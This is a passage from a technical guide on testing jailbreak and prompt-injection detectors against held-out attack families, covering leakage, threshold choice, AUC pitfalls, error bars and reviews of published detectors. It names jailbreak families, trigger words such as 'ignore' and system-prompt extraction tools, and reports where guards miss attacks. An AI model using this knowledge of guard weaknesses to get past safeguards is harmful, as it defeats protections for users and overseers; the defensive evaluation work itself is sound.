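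Suppose recall is 97% on familiar attacks, 95% with new payloads, 60% with new families and 35% when both are new. The classifier apparently relies mainly on wrappers, and familiar payloads account for up to 25 of the 60 points on new families. The 60% is still useful because attackers tend to want the same forbidden things, so a new strategy will often carry a payload the developer already has. The 35% is the safer figure for a claim about attacks that are new in both respects, but it comes from only 20 pairings, with five variants of each.

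This design comes from biology, where many models predict whether two things interact. *Uncover miRNA-Disease Association by Exploiting Global Network Similarity* credits Park and Marcotte with pointing out that such models perform differently depending on which halves of a test pair appeared in training. The paper sorts its own test pairs into the same four classes: both halves appeared in training, only the first did, only the second did, or neither did.

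How much difference this can make is clear from Atabaigi Elmi, Joeres and Kalinina (2026), in *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction*. They retrained four models that predict whether an enzyme acts on a small molecule. The dataset's usual split separates similar enzymes but ignores the molecules. The results for one of the models, FusionESP, were:

| What the split keeps out of training | AUC |
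|---|---|
| Similar enzymes only, by the usual method | 0.955 |
| Similar enzymes only, by a method that moves whole clusters | 0.912 |
| The exact test molecules | 0.724 |
| The test molecules and similar ones | 0.550 |
| Similar enzymes and similar molecules | 0.543 |

A split that was careful about enzymes had hidden the fact that the model was close to guessing on new molecules. Holding out the exact molecules revealed only part of this problem, because similar molecules stayed in training. Payload labels that match only identical wording would have the same weakness, since reworded versions of a test payload could stay in training.

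The two-way split also left less training data, since the team discarded pairs with one half on each side. To see whether this explained the result, the team split the same reduced data the usual way and got an AUC of 0.944. A jailbreak developer should run the same control by training a second classifier on 960 attacks drawn at random from all eight families and all 50 payloads, and testing it on the remaining attacks. These results do not show whether payloads or wrappers matter more for jailbreak classifiers, because the enzyme dataset had about nine times as many enzymes as molecules, and jailbreak datasets vary in how many payloads and wrappers they contain.

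A more general check is to compare scores on the grouped split with scores on a random one. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, which describes a program for splitting biological data by similarity, averages results over five splits of each kind. It treats consistently better scores under random splitting as evidence of leakage through similar examples.

### Augmenting, tuning and locking the test set

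The developer should add translations, paraphrases or other altered copies to the training data only after the split. This order keeps copies of training attacks out of the test set, but the altered copies can still bring a held-out family back into training. For example, if encodings are a held-out family, a program that augments the data by encoding some of the training prompts puts that kind of attack back. The developer can catch this by repeating step 7 after augmentation, provided that the program labels each altered copy with the technique it applied.

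The developer then has to choose settings, such as how long to train, which layer a probe reads and where to set the threshold. If the developer uses the test families to make these choices, those families are no longer unseen, even though the classifier never trains on them. The choice of settings can have a large effect on the score. Fomin tried seven combinations of layer and token position for a probe on one language model, and average accuracy on held-out datasets ranged from 71.6% to 82.3%. When he extended the comparison to other language models, he chose each one's layer and position by its accuracy on the same held-out datasets he used for the final scores. Those scores are probably somewhat too high, though still well below the scores under a random split.

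Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, were stricter. They built a monitor that raises an alarm when a stream of attacks matches no known source. A source, in their paper, is an attack method run against a particular language model. They chose the alarm threshold using only data from known sources. When they repeated the evaluation on a second split, they recalculated the threshold by the same rule and did not change the monitor's design.

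In the example, the developer could reserve one of the six training families for tuning. Before step 6, that leaves 1,000 attacks for training and 200 for choosing settings. Once the settings are final, the classifier can train on all six families. If recall is much higher on the tuning family than on the locked test families, the developer may have tuned too closely to that family, or its attacks may just be easier to detect. Repeating the tuning with a different family reserved helps show which explanation is right.

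Locking the test set means saving the files, writing down how the final score will be calculated, and logging every run. Each time a developer looks at the test results and changes the classifier in response, some information about the test families leaks into the design. The leak is visible when successive versions improve on the locked test but not on newly collected attacks.

### One held-out set or every family in turn

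A fixed held-out set needs only one training run. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) uses one with JailbreakV-28K, training on two of its attack families and testing on a third. The result depends heavily on which family is held out. Suppose that when each of the eight families in the example is held out, a classifier's recall on it is 95%, 92%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 50% and 30%. The mean is 74%, but a developer who holds out only two families will report between 40% and 93.5%, depending on the pair.

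With leave-one-family-out training, the result no longer depends on which families happen to be held out, and the developer can see which families the classifier handles poorly when it has not trained on them. It takes eight runs, or more if the developer also rotates the payloads. With the 50 payloads in five blocks of ten, there are 8 × 5 = 40 runs. Each trains on at most 7 × 40 × 5 = 1,400 attacks and tests on 50 whose family and payload are both new. Over the 40 runs, each of the 2,000 attacks is tested this way once, compared with only 100 attacks in the fixed design, though the 2,000 still come from only eight families.

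For a probe, 40 runs take little compute. Fomin reports that each run took minutes with a simple linear classifier, but warns that the compute needed could be prohibitive when every run means fine-tuning a large model. A bigger drawback is that by the end of a leave-one-family-out test, the developer has seen results for every family, so no untouched family is left for checking any change made in response.

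Combining the two methods is probably best. The developer holds out two families, runs leave-one-family-out on the other six to choose the settings, then trains on all six and tests once on the two held-out families. Comparing ten settings takes 60 training runs plus the final one. If that takes too much compute, using a single tuning family reduces the total to eleven.

### The harmless side of the split

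A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall on new families, so the harmless test data needs the same care as the attacks. Whole sources of harmless text should be held out, as Fomin's results on emails from the company Enron show. His probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the test emails when other Enron emails were in the training data, and 17.4% when he removed all Enron emails from training. The two tests used different samples of the emails, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The probe did well on some held-out sources, flagging only 0.4% of the instructions in the Dolly dataset. Training on related sources can also lower the false-positive rate on a held-out one. The average rate on five harmless datasets was 5.8% when Fomin held them out one at a time and 9.5% when he held them out together.

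The developer should also split harmless prompts by wrapper. If the developer holds out attacks that ask for a play, harmless requests for plays have to come out of the training set too. Otherwise the classifier still trains on that wrapper, with a harmless label. The same harmless prompt can also appear in several datasets, as Fomin found when he checked his collection for duplicates.

Logs of real conversations need a further check because some users paste attacks into chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists WildChat among the datasets that share 8-grams with published safety tests. A developer who labels all of WildChat harmless may therefore train the classifier to let some of the test attacks through.

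The held-out harmless set also has to be large enough to measure a low false-positive rate. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, 97% of the 3,296 test prompts from held-out datasets are attacks. That leaves about 100 harmless prompts, so each false alarm raises the false-positive rate by about one percentage point, which is too coarse to show whether a classifier meets a target of 0.1%.

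Most ordinary harmless text is easy to classify, so the test should include some harmless text that resembles attacks. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced such a set, called NotInject, for prompt-injection detectors. Li and Liu looked for words that are much more common in injections than in ordinary prompts, such as "ignore", and had a language model write harmless sentences containing them. NotInject has 339 prompts, with 113 each containing one, two or three of these trigger words. Meta's PromptGuard detector flagged 99% of them, and version 2 of ProtectAI's detector flagged 43%. Llama Guard 3, another Meta model, flagged only 0.3%, but it caught only 28% of the attacks in the same study.

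Newer guard models do much better, though trigger words still affect some of them. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the false-positive rate of IBM's Granite model rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard rose from zero to 3.5%, which is only four of 113 prompts.

*OR-Bench* tests a different weakness, using harmless prompts about subjects that sound dangerous. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write harmful requests and rewrite each one into five safe but suspicious-looking prompts. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. The benchmark contains 80,000 prompts that passed, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading chat models refused, and 600 harmful prompts. Rewrites of the same request are variants of each other, and this process could put some in the harmless set and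 others in the harmful set. A developer who trains on part of OR-Bench should therefore keep all the rewrites of a request on the same side of the split.

Neither benchmark can be used to estimate the false-positive rate in ordinary use, because their makers chose prompts to provoke false alarms. OR-Bench also has some wrong labels. By the team's illustrative calculation, up to about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote could be harmful, so a perfect classifier might appear to have a false-positive rate of nearly 2%. Results on these sets should be reported alongside the rate on ordinary text, not averaged with it.

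These sets count as held out only while nobody trains against them. *CAPTURE* (2025) trains its detector partly on harmless prompts that GPT-4o wrote using trigger words from NotInject. This may well reduce false alarms, but NotInject no longer measures that detector's behaviour on unfamiliar trigger words.

### What the base model has already read

Most safeguard classifiers start from a language model trained on a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. Goehausen and Sousa think that, for any modern model, this text almost certainly includes public prompt-injection datasets. Even if a developer removes a family from the classifier's own training data, the base model may still have been trained on hundreds of examples of it, perhaps with explanations of how they work. A probe has a similar problem, because the chat model whose activations it uses may have learned to refuse the held-out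 family during safety training.

If the base model has already read about the held-out attack family, the test can still support a claim about attacks that have been public for years, because the model will have the same knowledge when the classifier is in use. But a claim about attacks that nobody has invented yet needs test attacks that the base model can't have read. An ordinary family-disjoint test is accurately described as one in which the family was absent from the classifier's labelled training data.

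When the base model's training data is public, the developer can search it for the test attacks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* could apply its 8-gram test because the data from the later stages of training was available. For most commercial models this data isn't available, and the best substitute is to use attacks that first appeared after the model's training data ends. A new prompt may still use an old strategy, so the developer also has to check when the strategy first appeared.

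Newly written prompts are another option, but they need a fair comparison. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5 points. Young suggests that public test prompts had leaked into the guards' training data. That is possible, but the new prompts also differ in kind, and many present harmful requests as research or corporate work. According to the paper's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that seldom flags anything would therefore score much higher on the public set even without leakage.

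A better test would pair each public attack with a new one that uses the same strategy, makes a similar request and is about as long. If recall is 90% on the public attacks and 88% on the new ones, memorised prompts are not contributing much to recall. If recall is much lower on the new attacks, that is good evidence, though not proof, that memorised prompts are contributing. The test would not measure recall on strategies the base model has never seen, since both attacks in each pair use a known strategy.

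### Training data written by language models

Developers increasingly use language models to write training data, and held-out attacks can get in that way too. If a developer asks a model for a thousand varied jailbreaks, the model may well include some from the held-out families, even if the examples in the prompt leave those families out, because its own training data described them. The developer has to label the generated attacks by family, just like collected ones, and discard any that belong to a held-out family.

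Generated text can also carry over the content of a test without copying its wording. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that deleting a benchmark's original questions from the training set can leave behind paraphrases, synthetic data and text derived from another model's answers. A safeguard classifier may also pick up some information about the held-out families from its training labels if those labels came from an existing guard model that was trained on those families.

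A subtler problem arises when one model writes both the training and the test data. Li and Liu fed their detector, InjecGuard, every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it flagged. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts around combinations of one, two or three of those tokens, and retrained the detector with these prompts added. Its accuracy on NotInject, which was not used for training, rose from 64.3% to 87.3%.

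Finding the troublesome words without looking at the benchmark was a sound idea. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote both the harmless training prompts and NotInject, following the same instructions and using one to three trigger words per prompt. The detector may have learned to give less weight to trigger words, which would help with real users, or it may have learned to recognise how GPT-4o-mini writes harmless sentences on request. Either could explain the improvement on NotInject.

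To check whether the generator's style mattered, a developer can test on trigger-word prompts written by people or by an unrelated model. If accuracy stays near 87%, the style wasn't important. The same applies to attacks, so the developer should record which model wrote each item and what instructions and examples it was given, and treat that record as part of the source label. At least one test set should come from a generator that contributed nothing to training. Human-written attacks are better still, because two language models may have learned similar habits from the same web text.

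## Measuring and reporting the held-out gap

To interpret a classifier's recall on attacks from a family it was not trained on, readers need to know what its recall on those attacks would have been if the training data had included that family.

### Recall by family

For each family k, the developer trains a classifier without that family, sets the threshold to allow a fixed false-positive rate α, such as 1%, and measures recall Rₖ on the held-out family.

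With K families, the two most useful summaries are

average recall = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

worst-family recall = the smallest of R₁, R₂, …, R_K.

The average gives every family equal weight, whereas a large family can dominate the result when attacks are pooled. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested prompt-injection detectors at eBay on 41,981 attacks, 86% of them from a single dataset, and they warn that their pooled scores describe only that mixture. According to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a pooled score measures performance on a random item, and an equal-weight average measures performance on a random group. The equal-weight average is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants to know about new families.

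Worst-family recall matters because attackers can keep using whatever works. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found that a guard model let through 3% of attacks from one automated method and 19% from another, although the second had about a thirtieth of the search budget. But the lowest of several noisy recall estimates tends to understate the true worst-family recall. If true recall is 80% on each of ten families and the developer tests 20 prompts from each, the lowest measured recall will average about 66%. With very many groups, a low percentile is steadier than the minimum. Koh and colleagues reported accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile in a dataset of product reviews by thousands of people.

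The held-out gap for family k is

Gₖ = Sₖ − Rₖ,

where Sₖ is recall on the same test attacks by a second classifier that did train on other attacks from the family.

### Telling unseen from hard

A classifier may have low recall on a held-out family because it was not trained on that family, or because the family is hard to detect even with training. The mixed-training check that Koh and colleagues used on several datasets distinguishes between these explanations. In one case, they trained two models to find heads of wheat in field photographs and tested both on the same photographs from new regions. They swapped some photographs from those regions into the second model's training set. Accuracy was 63.3% with the swap and 49.6% without it, so difficulty alone did not explain the first model's lower accuracy.

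The same matched control works for attack families:

1. Divide the family's attacks into a training part and a test part, with no payload in both.
2. Train one classifier on a common set of attacks plus the training part of the family.
3. Train another on the same common set plus an equal number of extra attacks from other families.
4. Set both thresholds to the same false-positive rate, using the same harmless prompts, and test both classifiers on the test part.

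The extra attacks in step 3 should not use the test payloads either. Both classifiers must use the same settings and the same amount of training data, because a difference in either will account for part of the gap.

These invented results show three patterns that a developer might find.

| Family | Recall with the family in training | Recall without it | Held-out gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 96% | 90% | 6 points |
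| Encoding | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Ethical appeal | 95% | 38% | 57 points |

Encoding attacks are hard for the classifier even when it has trained on them. Its 55% recall on held-out encoding attacks is 29 points below its 84% average on familiar families, but unfamiliarity accounts for only five of those points. Without the matched control, a developer might blame unfamiliarity for the whole drop. Collecting more encoding attacks probably won't help much, though a larger classifier or cleaner labels might.

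Ethical appeals are the only attack family for which the result depends heavily on whether the classifier has trained on that family. The classifier catches nearly all of these attacks after training on similar ones, and fewer than half otherwise. The developer can fix this weakness by adding examples, but the classifier may also miss many attacks from families for which nobody has examples yet.

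Recall on role play is high in both columns, but the share of attacks that the classifier misses rises two and a half times, from 4% to 10%. A report should therefore give both recall figures, not just the difference.

The gap depends on how many examples of the family the comparison classifier received. Five examples may produce a much smaller gap than 500, so the report should state the number. The gap also varies by chance between training runs. When Koh and colleagues retrained their tumour detector several times, its accuracy on slides from a new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs. A five-point gap from one run of each classifier could easily be noise, so the developer should train each version several times.

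### Setting the threshold without the held-out attacks

Developers usually set the threshold using only harmless prompts. This keeps the test realistic, because nobody can tune a threshold on attacks that don't exist yet.

Tuning the threshold on the held-out attacks can raise the score a great deal. Fomin found that the threshold with the best F1 score was 0.01 on two of his held-out datasets and 0.73 on another. On BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in outside content, F1 was 17 points lower at the default threshold of 0.5 than at the best one. A developer who tuned on BIPIA would report the higher score, even though the best threshold could not have been known in advance. Much of the 17-point difference probably comes from the mix of data, since 95% of BIPIA's examples are attacks and a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.98. Holding the false-positive rate constant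 avoids this problem.

Fixing recall instead can give an unusable threshold. Lan and colleagues set a language-model judge's threshold to prioritize catching attacks. On the data they used to set it, the judge caught every attack but also flagged 98.6% of the harmless inputs.

The harmless prompts used to set the threshold should also be separate from the harmless test set. *PromptShield* (2025), a paper on a prompt-injection detector, set thresholds on its evaluation data, and its authors write that they should have used validation data. The mistake probably changed recall only a little, because they were aiming for a fixed false-positive rate. But it means the paper can't show whether a threshold chosen in advance would have kept that rate on new text.

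Such thresholds sometimes block far more harmless prompts than intended. Alotaibi and Ahmed set a probe's threshold to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. It then blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a jailbreak benchmark and 15% of a sample from OR-Bench. Both sets contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so some increase was likely, but 26% is far above the 1% target. A report should state both the target false-positive rate and the rate measured on each harmless test set.

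In a leave-one-family-out test, each classifier needs its own threshold, because separately trained classifiers can put their scores on different scales. The developer should also check that the false-positive rates match on the harmless test set. If the classifier trained without the family flags 2% of harmless prompts and the one trained with it flags 1%, the first will probably catch more attacks than it would at a 1% false-positive rate, making the gap look too small.

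The target false-positive rate, α, also needs to be set before the test, because detection rates can depend heavily on it. The best detector in *PromptShield* caught 94.8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% and 65.3% at 0.1%. A low α also requires many harmless prompts for setting the threshold. With 1,000 prompts, an α of 0.1% leaves only one above the threshold, so the threshold depends largely on that prompt. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* reported no false positives, but this is limited evidence because each run had only about 1,000 harmless test prompts. Zero false positives in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

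### Why AUC can hide the fall

AUC compares attacks with all harmless prompts, while recall at a 1% false-positive rate depends on how attacks compare with the highest-scoring 1% of harmless prompts. In an extreme case, a classifier trained on an attack family might score every test attack from that family above 99.5% of harmless prompts. Its AUC is 0.995, and its recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 100%. Without the family in training, it might score every attack above only 95% of harmless prompts. AUC falls to 0.95, but recall falls to zero because every attack is below the threshold.

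The Llama-2 results of Tehabsim and colleagues showed that real detectors can come close to this. The detector with the higher AUC can also be less useful in practice. In *PromptShield*, a detector with an AUC of 0.976 caught 43.2% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, while one with an AUC of 0.960 caught 67.3%. Nor does a high AUC show that the threshold is sensible. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.92 for Meta's PromptGuard on one benchmark where it flagged 89% of the harmless items.

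AUC is still worth reporting beside recall, as *LlamaFirewall* (2025) does for a later version of Meta's detector. If AUC is high and recall is low, many of the missed attacks may lie just below the threshold, and more work on the highest-scoring harmless prompts might recover them. The scores of the missed attacks will show whether they are that close. Lan and colleagues found that a Meta detector with an AUC of 0.757 gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of 0.011, far below the default threshold of 0.5. They also rescaled its scores to estimate probability better. This made the detector less overconfident but did not change the order of the scores, so AUC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate stayed the same.

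A further problem arises when a developer pools scores from separately trained classifiers and calculates a single AUC. Two classifiers might each rank their own test items perfectly:

| | Scores of harmless prompts | Scores of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.0 to 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Classifier B | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 0.9 |

Two classifiers, A and B, can each have an AUC of 1 on their own test prompts even if A scores its attacks lower than B scores its harmless prompts. If each classifier scores equally many attacks and harmless prompts, and both test sets are the same size, pooling the scores ranks a quarter of the attack-harmless pairs in the wrong order and gives an AUC of 0.75.

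Holding out data can create such differences by itself. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows this for tests that hold out one item at a time. Removing an attack leaves slightly fewer attacks in the training data, so the model gives slightly lower scores, including to that attack. Removing a harmless item has the opposite effect. On random data, where a fair AUC is 0.5, the pooled AUC of a common linear classifier averaged 0.23. Austin and colleagues corrected the bias by also removing a training item of the opposite class each time, which keeps the class balance constant.

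The bias shrank in their simulations as the held-out groups grew, but those groups were random draws from both classes. A held-out attack dataset may contain only attacks, so removing it shifts the class balance of the training data much more. Fomin pooled scores from 17 held-out datasets into one AUC and gave the two classes equal total weight in training. That weighting should reduce the bias, though it doesn't put the classifiers' scores on the same scale.

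The remedy is to compare only scores from the same classifier. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) notes that averaging AUC over the separate runs removes the negative bias but makes estimates noisier on small datasets. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of eye-movement data, checked this by shuffling the labels. In one task with unbalanced groups, pooled AUC averaged 0.41, while AUC within each balanced group averaged close to 0.5. Averaging is easy in a leave-one-family-out test because every classifier scores the same harmless test set, so the developer can calculate one AUC for each held-out family and take the mean.

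### How much certainty a few families give

If a classifier is tested on 200 prompts from each of five held-out families and its recall is 95%, 92%, 90%, 60% and 38%, its average recall is 75%. The usual error bar treats the 1,000 prompts as independent, which gives a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000), or 1.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the interval is 75% ± 3 points.

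That is about right for more prompts from the same five families. A claim about families in general rests on five observations, and they vary widely. Their standard deviation s is 25 points, so the interval is

average ± t × s / √K = 75 ± 2.78 × 25 / √5 = 75 ± 31 points.

The multiplier t is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five values give only a rough estimate of the spread. The interval runs from 44% to an impossible 106%, so the formula is only a rough guide with so few families. Adding prompts from the same families would hardly narrow the interval. With 2,000 prompts from each family, the error bar based on prompts would shrink to less than one point, but the one based on families would stay at about 31 points. If other families vary as much as these five, the developer would need about 27 families in total to reduce the family-based error bar to ten points.

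Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for test items that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. In its terms,

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of items, sᵢ is 1 if the classifier catches attack i and 0 if it misses it, and s̄ is the average of the sᵢ. The sum covers every ordered pair of different attacks in the same family. If the classifier tends to catch or miss whole families, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that the grouped standard error was about three times the ordinary one. For the five families, the grouped standard error is 10 points, about seven times the ordinary one.

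Multiplying the standard error of 10 points by 1.96 gives an error bar of ±20 points, which is still too narrow because the formula is meant for many groups. Correcting the standard error for the small number of families raises it to 11.2 points, and multiplying by 2.78 instead of 1.96 widens the error bar to ±31 points. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to such calculations, advises particular caution with about 12 groups or fewer, and few jailbreak taxonomies have many more than that.

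Another way to get an error bar is to resample by family. A program draws five families at random from the five, allowing repeats, keeps all the prompts from each family it draws, and calculates average recall. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form what is called a bootstrap interval. Resampling individual prompts would give the misleading ±3 again. But with five families, even resampling by family gives only about ±20, which is too narrow for the same reason as before. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that bootstrap intervals perform poorly on small evaluations, and recommends other methods, including Bayesian ones. Resampling by family is therefore better suited to tests with dozens of families. With five, the clearest report gives all five recalls and the t-based interval. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for grouped and paired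 error bars, but a developer with few families should check which small-sample correction any such tool applies.

Comparing two classifiers on the same families can be much more precise than estimating either one's average recall, because a hard family lowers both scores. If a new classifier beats the old one by 3, 4, 2, 5 and 6 points on the five families, its average advantage is 4 ± 2 points. The developer can be fairly confident that the new classifier is better, even though each one's average recall is uncertain by about 30 points. The held-out gap is also a paired difference, but pairing helps only when the differences are similar across families. The gaps of 6, 5 and 57 points in the earlier table average 23 ± 74 points, so their average is almost useless for predicting the gap on another family.

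All these intervals treat the tested families as a random sample of the families that attackers will use. But the test contains only families that somebody has already noticed and collected, and attackers look for families that the classifier misses. Even the wide interval may therefore be too optimistic.

### Checking that the attacks still work

Many collected attacks don't work. In the Italian red-teaming data of Giarrusso and colleagues, success rates for the seven attack families ranged from 9.4% to 17.2%. Flagging a failed attack raises a classifier's measured recall without preventing any harm.

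A classifier's recall on all attacks can be very different from its recall on the attacks that work, which matter most. For example, if 30 of 200 test attacks work, and the classifier flags 160 of the 170 that fail but only 10 of the 30 that work, its recall is 85% overall and 33% on the attacks that work. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that, with Llama-2 as the guarded model, a probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts (64%), yet results were almost the same as with no defence because the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. A simple filter for unusual text blocked only 295 of the 800, but these included prompts that would otherwise have succeeded.

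To check that the test attacks work, the developer should send each one to the chat model with the safeguard classifier switched off and see whether it gives a harmful answer. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) takes a subset of confirmed jailbreaks and counts how many its input detector misses, then how many of those its output stage catches. The developer should try each attack several times, because a model's answers vary, and have people check a sample of any automatic grader's decisions. Deciding what counts as a working attack before looking at the classifier's scores prevents the developer from discarding inconvenient misses.

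The choice of unguarded model greatly affects how often an attack succeeds. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the same attack method obtained harmful answers for about 74 of 100 requests on Vicuna and about 15 of 100 on Llama-2. A developer making a claim about one product should use that product's own model. For a more general claim, the developer would do better to try several models and keep any attack that works on at least one, because an attack that fails on the current model may work on a later one.

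Recall on the full set is still useful for an input classifier, because failed attempts can reveal a user who is trying to break the safeguards, and a developer may well want to flag them. But an output classifier has nothing to flag when the model refuses. If it flags all 30 harmful answers in the example and ignores the 170 refusals, counting all 200 attacks would give it a recall of 15%, even though it made no mistakes.

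The check should come after every step that alters the attacks. Translation or paraphrase can garble a payload, and if this happens more often in one family than in others, the held-out gaps are no longer comparable. When few attacks in a family pass the check, the report should give the number that passed next to the percentage.

### Reporting checklist

A report of a held-out test should include:

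- the name of each held-out family, the patterns inside it, and whether its payloads, sources and languages also appear in training
- the number of test attacks and distinct payloads in each family
- recall on each family with and without the family in training, the gap between them, the total number of training attacks in both cases, and the number from the tested family
- average recall with equal weight for each family, and the name and recall of the worst family
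- the target false-positive rate, the harmless text that set the threshold, and the measured rate on each harmless test set
- AUC for each held-out family, calculated from one classifier's scores at a time
- the number of families behind any error bar and the method used to calculate it
- the share of attacks in each family that worked on an unguarded model, the name of that model, who or what graded the answers, and recall on both the working attacks and the full set
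- the number of training runs behind each figure, and how many times anyone looked at the test results before settling on the final classifier

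## Results when whole attack strategies are held out

Few studies have held out whole attack strategies, and their results range from near-perfect recall to worse than guessing. None of the studies below ran the matched control, in which a second classifier trains on the tested family, so readers have to infer from each test's design how much a score depends on whether the classifier trained on similar attacks.

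### Five jailbreak patterns

Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model with 110 million parameters, to distinguish 1,483 jailbreaks from 13,735 ordinary prompts, all in English. Over 30 random splits, mean AUC was 0.997 and mean recall was 98.3%. The paper doesn't report a false-positive rate, but the accuracy of 98.4% implies that the classifier flagged about 1.6% of ordinary prompts. The team then held out five jailbreak patterns, one at a time.

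| Held-out pattern | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Superior model | 100% | 1.00 |
| Sudo mode | 100% | 1.00 |
| Character role play | 96% | 0.99 |
| Simulate jailbreaking | 96% | 0.99 |
| Ethical appeal | 92% | 0.99 |

The worst result is only about six points below recall on the random splits, but the share of missed attacks is nearly five times as high (8% against 1.7%). The team's explanation is that ethical appeal differs most in meaning from the other patterns, and that holding out role play, the most common pattern, leaves the least training data. Both ideas are plausible, but five results are weak evidence for them. "Simulate jailbreaking" did no better than role play, even though it had two sibling patterns in training. The results table also omits the number of test prompts, so the 8% could be one missed prompt out of twelve.

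These tests are easier than they look because the training data includes attacks closely related to the held-out ones and because a classifier assigned the labels (see the section on grouping). Prompts could also have several labels, so some of the held-out ethical appeals may also have used role play, which the classifier being tested had trained on.

The paper also doesn't say whether the team augmented the data with altered copies of prompts before or after splitting it. If the team made the copies first, the random splits put altered copies of many test prompts in the training set, and the 98.3% is too high. The held-out tests should be less affected, because an altered copy normally belongs to the same pattern as its original and moves to the test set with it. But if the labelling classifier recognised an ethical appeal in the original and missed it in the reworded copy, the copy stayed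 in the training set.

My biggest doubt about the data would remain even if the labels were perfect. A classifier can learn the jailbreaks' shared vocabulary from four patterns and use it to catch the fifth, whatever the fifth pattern's strategy is. A simple model that uses only word frequencies, ignoring word order, reached an AUC of 0.986 and recall of 95.7% on the random splits. The most common keywords in the jailbreaks include "openai", "chatgpt", "guidelines" and "dan", the name of a well-known jailbreak persona. Many of the prompts evidently target one company's chatbot and talk about its rules.

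That generalisation is still useful, since people still write jailbreaks of this kind. But it is weak evidence that BERT would catch an ethical appeal that never mentions OpenAI or its guidelines. The team ran only BERT in the held-out tests. Running the word-frequency model on them as well would show how much of the recall comes from vocabulary alone.

### Four tools for extracting hidden instructions

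The leave-one-family-out test in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* produced even higher recall, for a different reason. Its detector, AdvGuard, mainly examines how a user's queries relate to one another. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one, provided the two are similar enough, and gives every linked group a score:

s = the sum of the similarities along the group's links.

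If a program sends 40 rewordings of one request, joined by 39 links with a similarity of 0.8 each, the group scores about 31. Two related questions from an ordinary user might score 0.8. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high scores, and a small neural network then classifies each group using the pattern and strength of its links, but not the text of the requests.

The team held out each of four attack programs in turn. Recall was 99.9% on one and 100% on the other three. These programs produce many related queries as they search for one that works, so a network trained on three of them has already learned most of what it needs to recognise the fourth. The harmless test prompts also came from the same sources as the training prompts, because the team split them at random instead of holding out whole sources.

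Two other results in the paper suggest that the held-out test was easy. The statistical test, which involves no training on attacks, alone caught at least 99.7% of attacks mixed into three collections of ordinary conversations, with a false-positive rate between 0% and 6.7%. And in the paper's main experiment, where the team did not deliberately hold out any family, recall was between 91% and 100%, lower than in the held-out test. This is probably because the main experiment mixed attack queries into a stream of harmless ones, while the held-out test gave the network graphs that were already built.

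So AdvGuard probably generalises to new tools that work by repeated rewording. This may not hold for attackers who succeed with one or two queries, as the team acknowledges that very short sessions may escape early detection. AdvGuard has a separate classifier for single queries, but it caught only 69% of attacks when the team used it alone on the conversation data.

Published guards that read one query at a time had much more uneven results on the same four programs. The second version of Meta's PromptGuard caught between 94% and 97% of the queries from one program, about 57% from another and about 35% from LeakAgent, an attack program trained by reinforcement learning. Recall for LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit, fell less, from at least 92% to about 72%. Both guards were tested as released, and nobody compared them with versions trained on LeakAgent, so these drops don't measure a held-out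 gap. The guards may have missed queries because the attacks were unfamiliar, or because they read queries one at a time and each looks harmless on its own. The second explanation is more likely, because AdvGuard had 100% recall on LeakAgent when that program was held out.

### Detectors trained without jailbreaks

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that trains on no jailbreaks, so every attack is held out. The detector learns what harmless prompts look like inside a language model and flags prompts that differ from them. It still needs some plain harmful requests for comparison.

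The detector stores the activations of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. For a new prompt, it goes through the model's layers one by one:

1. Sort the 1,600 reference prompts by how close their activations at this layer are to the new prompt's.
2. Find the ten nearest harmless references and note their positions in the sorted list.
3. Record the average of those positions as the layer's rank, r.

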